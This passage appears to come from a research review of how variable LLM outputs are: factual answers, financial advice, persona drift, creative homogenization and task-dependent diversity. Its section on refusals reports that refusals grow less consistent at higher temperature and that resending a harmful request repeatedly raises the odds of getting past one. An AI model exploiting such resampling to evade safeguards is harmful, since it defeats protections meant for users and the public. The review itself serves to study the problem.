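More randomness makes factual answers less stable. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* asked GPT-4o questions with one correct answer, five times each. It averaged 1.57 different answers per question at temperature 0, 2.11 at 1 and 2.38 at 2. Nearly all the questions came from a set designed to be hard for models, so much of this variation was probably guessing. A lower temperature makes a model repeat one guess more often, but the guess may still be wrong. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), lower temperatures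 also made models more consistent, but temperature had no clear relationship with accuracy.

### The same advice

A chatbot can change its wording without changing its advice. *Ask Again* (2026) repeatedly asked several chatbots for recommendation lists and scored each pair of lists for similarity, with 1 meaning identical rankings. Fewer than one pair of answers in a thousand had exactly the same text, but the lists averaged about 0.95 for ChatGPT, which was running GPT-5.5, and 0.69 for Gemini.

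*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that models' financial advice varied more with a household's stated willingness to take risk than with randomness. The researchers gave seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the profiles of 800 real American households and asked what share of their financial assets to hold in stocks. Repeating a prompt changed the recommendation by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, while changing a household's answer to a question about how much risk it would accept changed it by 24 to 35 points. Setting the temperature to zero had no detectable effect on these larger swings. In the underlying survey, 41% of households gave a different answer to the risk question two years later.

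When Bakshi and colleagues warned the models that the client's answer about risk was unreliable, the advice became more uniform, but the recommended share of stocks for people unwilling to take any risk rose from 4% to 22%. Asking the client one clarifying question worked better in a scripted test. It cut the average swing in the advice from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected a mistaken answer, but still let the advice change when the client confirmed the new answer.

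Developers can't always turn off randomness. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 doesn't let users set its temperature to zero. Rating answers one at a time doesn't reliably catch contradictions. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), two answers from Gemini 3.1 about file permissions each scored 9 or higher for quality, but only one recommended stricter settings for private data.

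### A stable persona

*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions. Some models' personas drifted substantially, while others hardly changed. Most of the drift was in tone and in how the models presented themselves. Condensing the conversation history didn't reliably reset the persona.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracked the activations of three open models, found drift most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, while coding conversations generally stayed stable. The results may differ because the papers studied different models and a change in tone might not show up in those activations.

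This drift developed over a conversation, so it isn't evidence that randomness makes a persona less stable. *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests on language models, does report that personality scores changed with temperature, but some of that work used GPT-3, and a questionnaire doesn't test whether a persona lasts through a conversation. A diversity reward could plausibly do more damage to consistency, because it would favour one gruff reply among seven cheerful ones if its classifier treated tone as a meaningful difference.

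### Stable refusals

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made refusals less consistent in *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), which tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request five times at each temperature, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or complied. Depending on the model, the five judgments were not all the same for 4.9 to 12.0% of requests at temperature 0 and 12.6 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Some of these differences came from errors by the judge, and the much larger models behind commercial chatbots may behave differently.

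On average, the models didn't comply more often at higher temperatures. They complied least at temperature 1, possibly because some answers had become incoherent. But someone who wants a harmful answer can keep trying. If a model independently refuses a request 95% of the time, a person who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting past the refusal at least once.

Instability also depended on the subject. The models were by far the least consistent when responding to requests for copyrighted text, but they handled requests about self-harm very consistently. Larsen suggests that safety training gives models clearer guidance on self-harm.

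### What should vary depends on the task

Models already vary more on some questions than on others. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about one paper eight times. The average similarity between runs was 0.92 for factual questions, such as the paper's publication details, but 0.66 across all 44.

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* argues that developers should encourage only the differences that matter for a given task. It sorts requests into eight categories, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference.

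For example, 196 always has nine positive divisors, but the method of counting them can vary. One answer could factor 196 into 2² × 7² and multiply (2 + 1) by (2 + 1). Another could list the factor pairs, from 1 × 196 to 14 × 14, and count 14 only once. A student who didn't follow one explanation might understand the other.

A story's plot, setting, characters and tone should be free to vary within the user's instructions. If a parent asks for a short bedtime story without monsters, every version should be short and monster-free. Each story should also be internally consistent, so a character called Nadia should keep her name until the end.

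Answers to a contested political question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, should cover the same facts and main positions each time, though the wording and examples can vary. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that when people's values differ, a homogeneous model represents only part of the range. It would be better to include several views in every answer than to choose a side at random for each user, since random choice would still show each person only one side. The eight-category scheme groups opinions with advice such as gift ideas and treats different views in separate answers as useful variety, which suits gifts better than politics.

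Chatbots' political judgments can also vary without deliberate randomness. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) questioned chatbots every day. On several days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 rated the reforms as less contested and their effects as smaller than usual, and also reported a later knowledge cutoff. This suggests that users were getting a different model or configuration under the same name, which setting the temperature to zero wouldn't prevent.

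### What one person prefers and what thousands receive

Someone who wants a single answer may reasonably prefer the typical one, which is often safe, even if thousands of people then receive nearly the same text.

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) studied a similar conflict by asking 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group worked alone. A second group received five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use, adapt or ignore. A third group wrote their own metaphors and got AI suggestions only for the accompanying explanations. Separate participants rated the results without knowing who had used AI.

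People who received suggested metaphors scored 3 to 4 points higher out of 100 for aptness and explanation, but their metaphors were more alike. Average similarity to the centre of the group rose from 0.421 to 0.457 among native English speakers and from 0.398 to 0.451 among non-native speakers. When people wrote their own metaphors and used AI only for the explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those written without AI, but the explanations made the entries more alike in style.

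*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that collective diversity keeps falling as more people use the same AI agent, even as individual quality improves. However, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) found that plot suggestions from ten different AI personas could keep people's stories as diverse as those written without AI.

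Ratings of single answers can't measure the value of variety across answers. Suppose ten guests ask the cooking assistant what to bring to a shared dinner. Each would rate an omelette 0.9 and salmon 0.8, so the assistant tells all ten to bring an omelette. If it suggested salmon to one guest instead, that guest's rating would fall by 0.1, but having a second dish might be worth 0.05 to each of the ten guests, or 0.5 in total. The group would then gain 0.4 overall, but the ratings would show only the loss of 0.1.

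Collecting more of these ratings wouldn't help, because each rating would be the same whether one guest or all ten got the omelette. Even with a set-level reward such as DARLING's, the developer has to decide how much repetition matters. To estimate that, researchers could ask people to judge whole sets of answers or find out how much the guests enjoyed the dinner.

The harm from similar answers also depends on whether they end up in the same place. Ten households can all follow a model's suggestion to make omelettes and lose nothing, but ten applicants who send one university nearly identical essays may all suffer. A uniform penalty on repetition would apply equally to both cases.

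### Varying only some prompts

A selective scheme tries to add variety only where it helps. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, the model first classifies the request and then receives a matching instruction. For a story, the instruction asks for different creative elements. For a question with one correct answer, it says that the answer should stay the same. The table shows how many meaningfully different answers GPT-4o gave in five attempts:

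| Method | One correct answer | Creative writing | Advice or opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 1.57 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| Temperature 2 | 2.38 | 1.89 | 1.24 |
| General request for a different response | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.84 |
| Instruction matched to the task | 1.06 | 3.31 | 3.20 |

Raising the temperature added more variety to factual answers than to stories or advice, the reverse of what most users need. The matched instruction did much better. However, GPT-4o had its earlier answers in context when it wrote each new one, so the score of 1.06 shows only that it would repeat an answer within a conversation. It doesn't show that two people asking separately would get the same answer.

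The scheme depends on correct classification. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the same category as the human labels for 82 to 86% of prompts, but two smaller open models matched them for only 56% and 46%. Even the more accurate models could cause trouble if most requests need a single answer. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests are factual and 100 are creative, and the classifier is right 86% of the time on both. It would add variety to 86 creative requests and 126 factual ones. This example exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some errors only confuse two open-ended categories, which does less harm than mistaking a fact for an opinion.

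The scheme may push the model to invent alternatives to the correct answer if it treats a factual question as open-ended, or to keep writing the same story if it treats a story request as factual. Misclassifying a harmful request as creative writing could be worse, since asking for several different responses gives the model more chances to comply.

Disagreement among several sampled answers is an unreliable sign that a question is open-ended. A model that doesn't know a fact may give five different guesses, while a collapsed model may write the same story five times. Using disagreement to decide where to add variety would then add it to the factual answer but not to the story. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a method misclassifies the model's own variation as ambiguity in the question.

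The reason a question has several answers also matters. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes questions that leave out a necessary constraint from fully specified questions that still have many valid answers. "How long should I bake it?" leaves out what is being baked, so the assistant should ask instead of picking a time at random.

*Control the Temperature* (2025) applies randomness selectively, switching between the most probable token and high-temperature sampling as the model writes. This improved the trade-off between quality and diversity on maths problems. Liu and colleagues' program, which chooses a model for each prompt, worked poorly when the style of request differed from its training. On requests for every valid answer, it scored 26.3% when trained on such requests, but 14.4% when trained on requests for a single answer.

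A developer could avoid some classification errors by letting users decide when they want variety, for example with a button for requesting another idea. This would help someone who is tired of omelettes, but not the guests at the shared dinner, because none of them would know to press the button.
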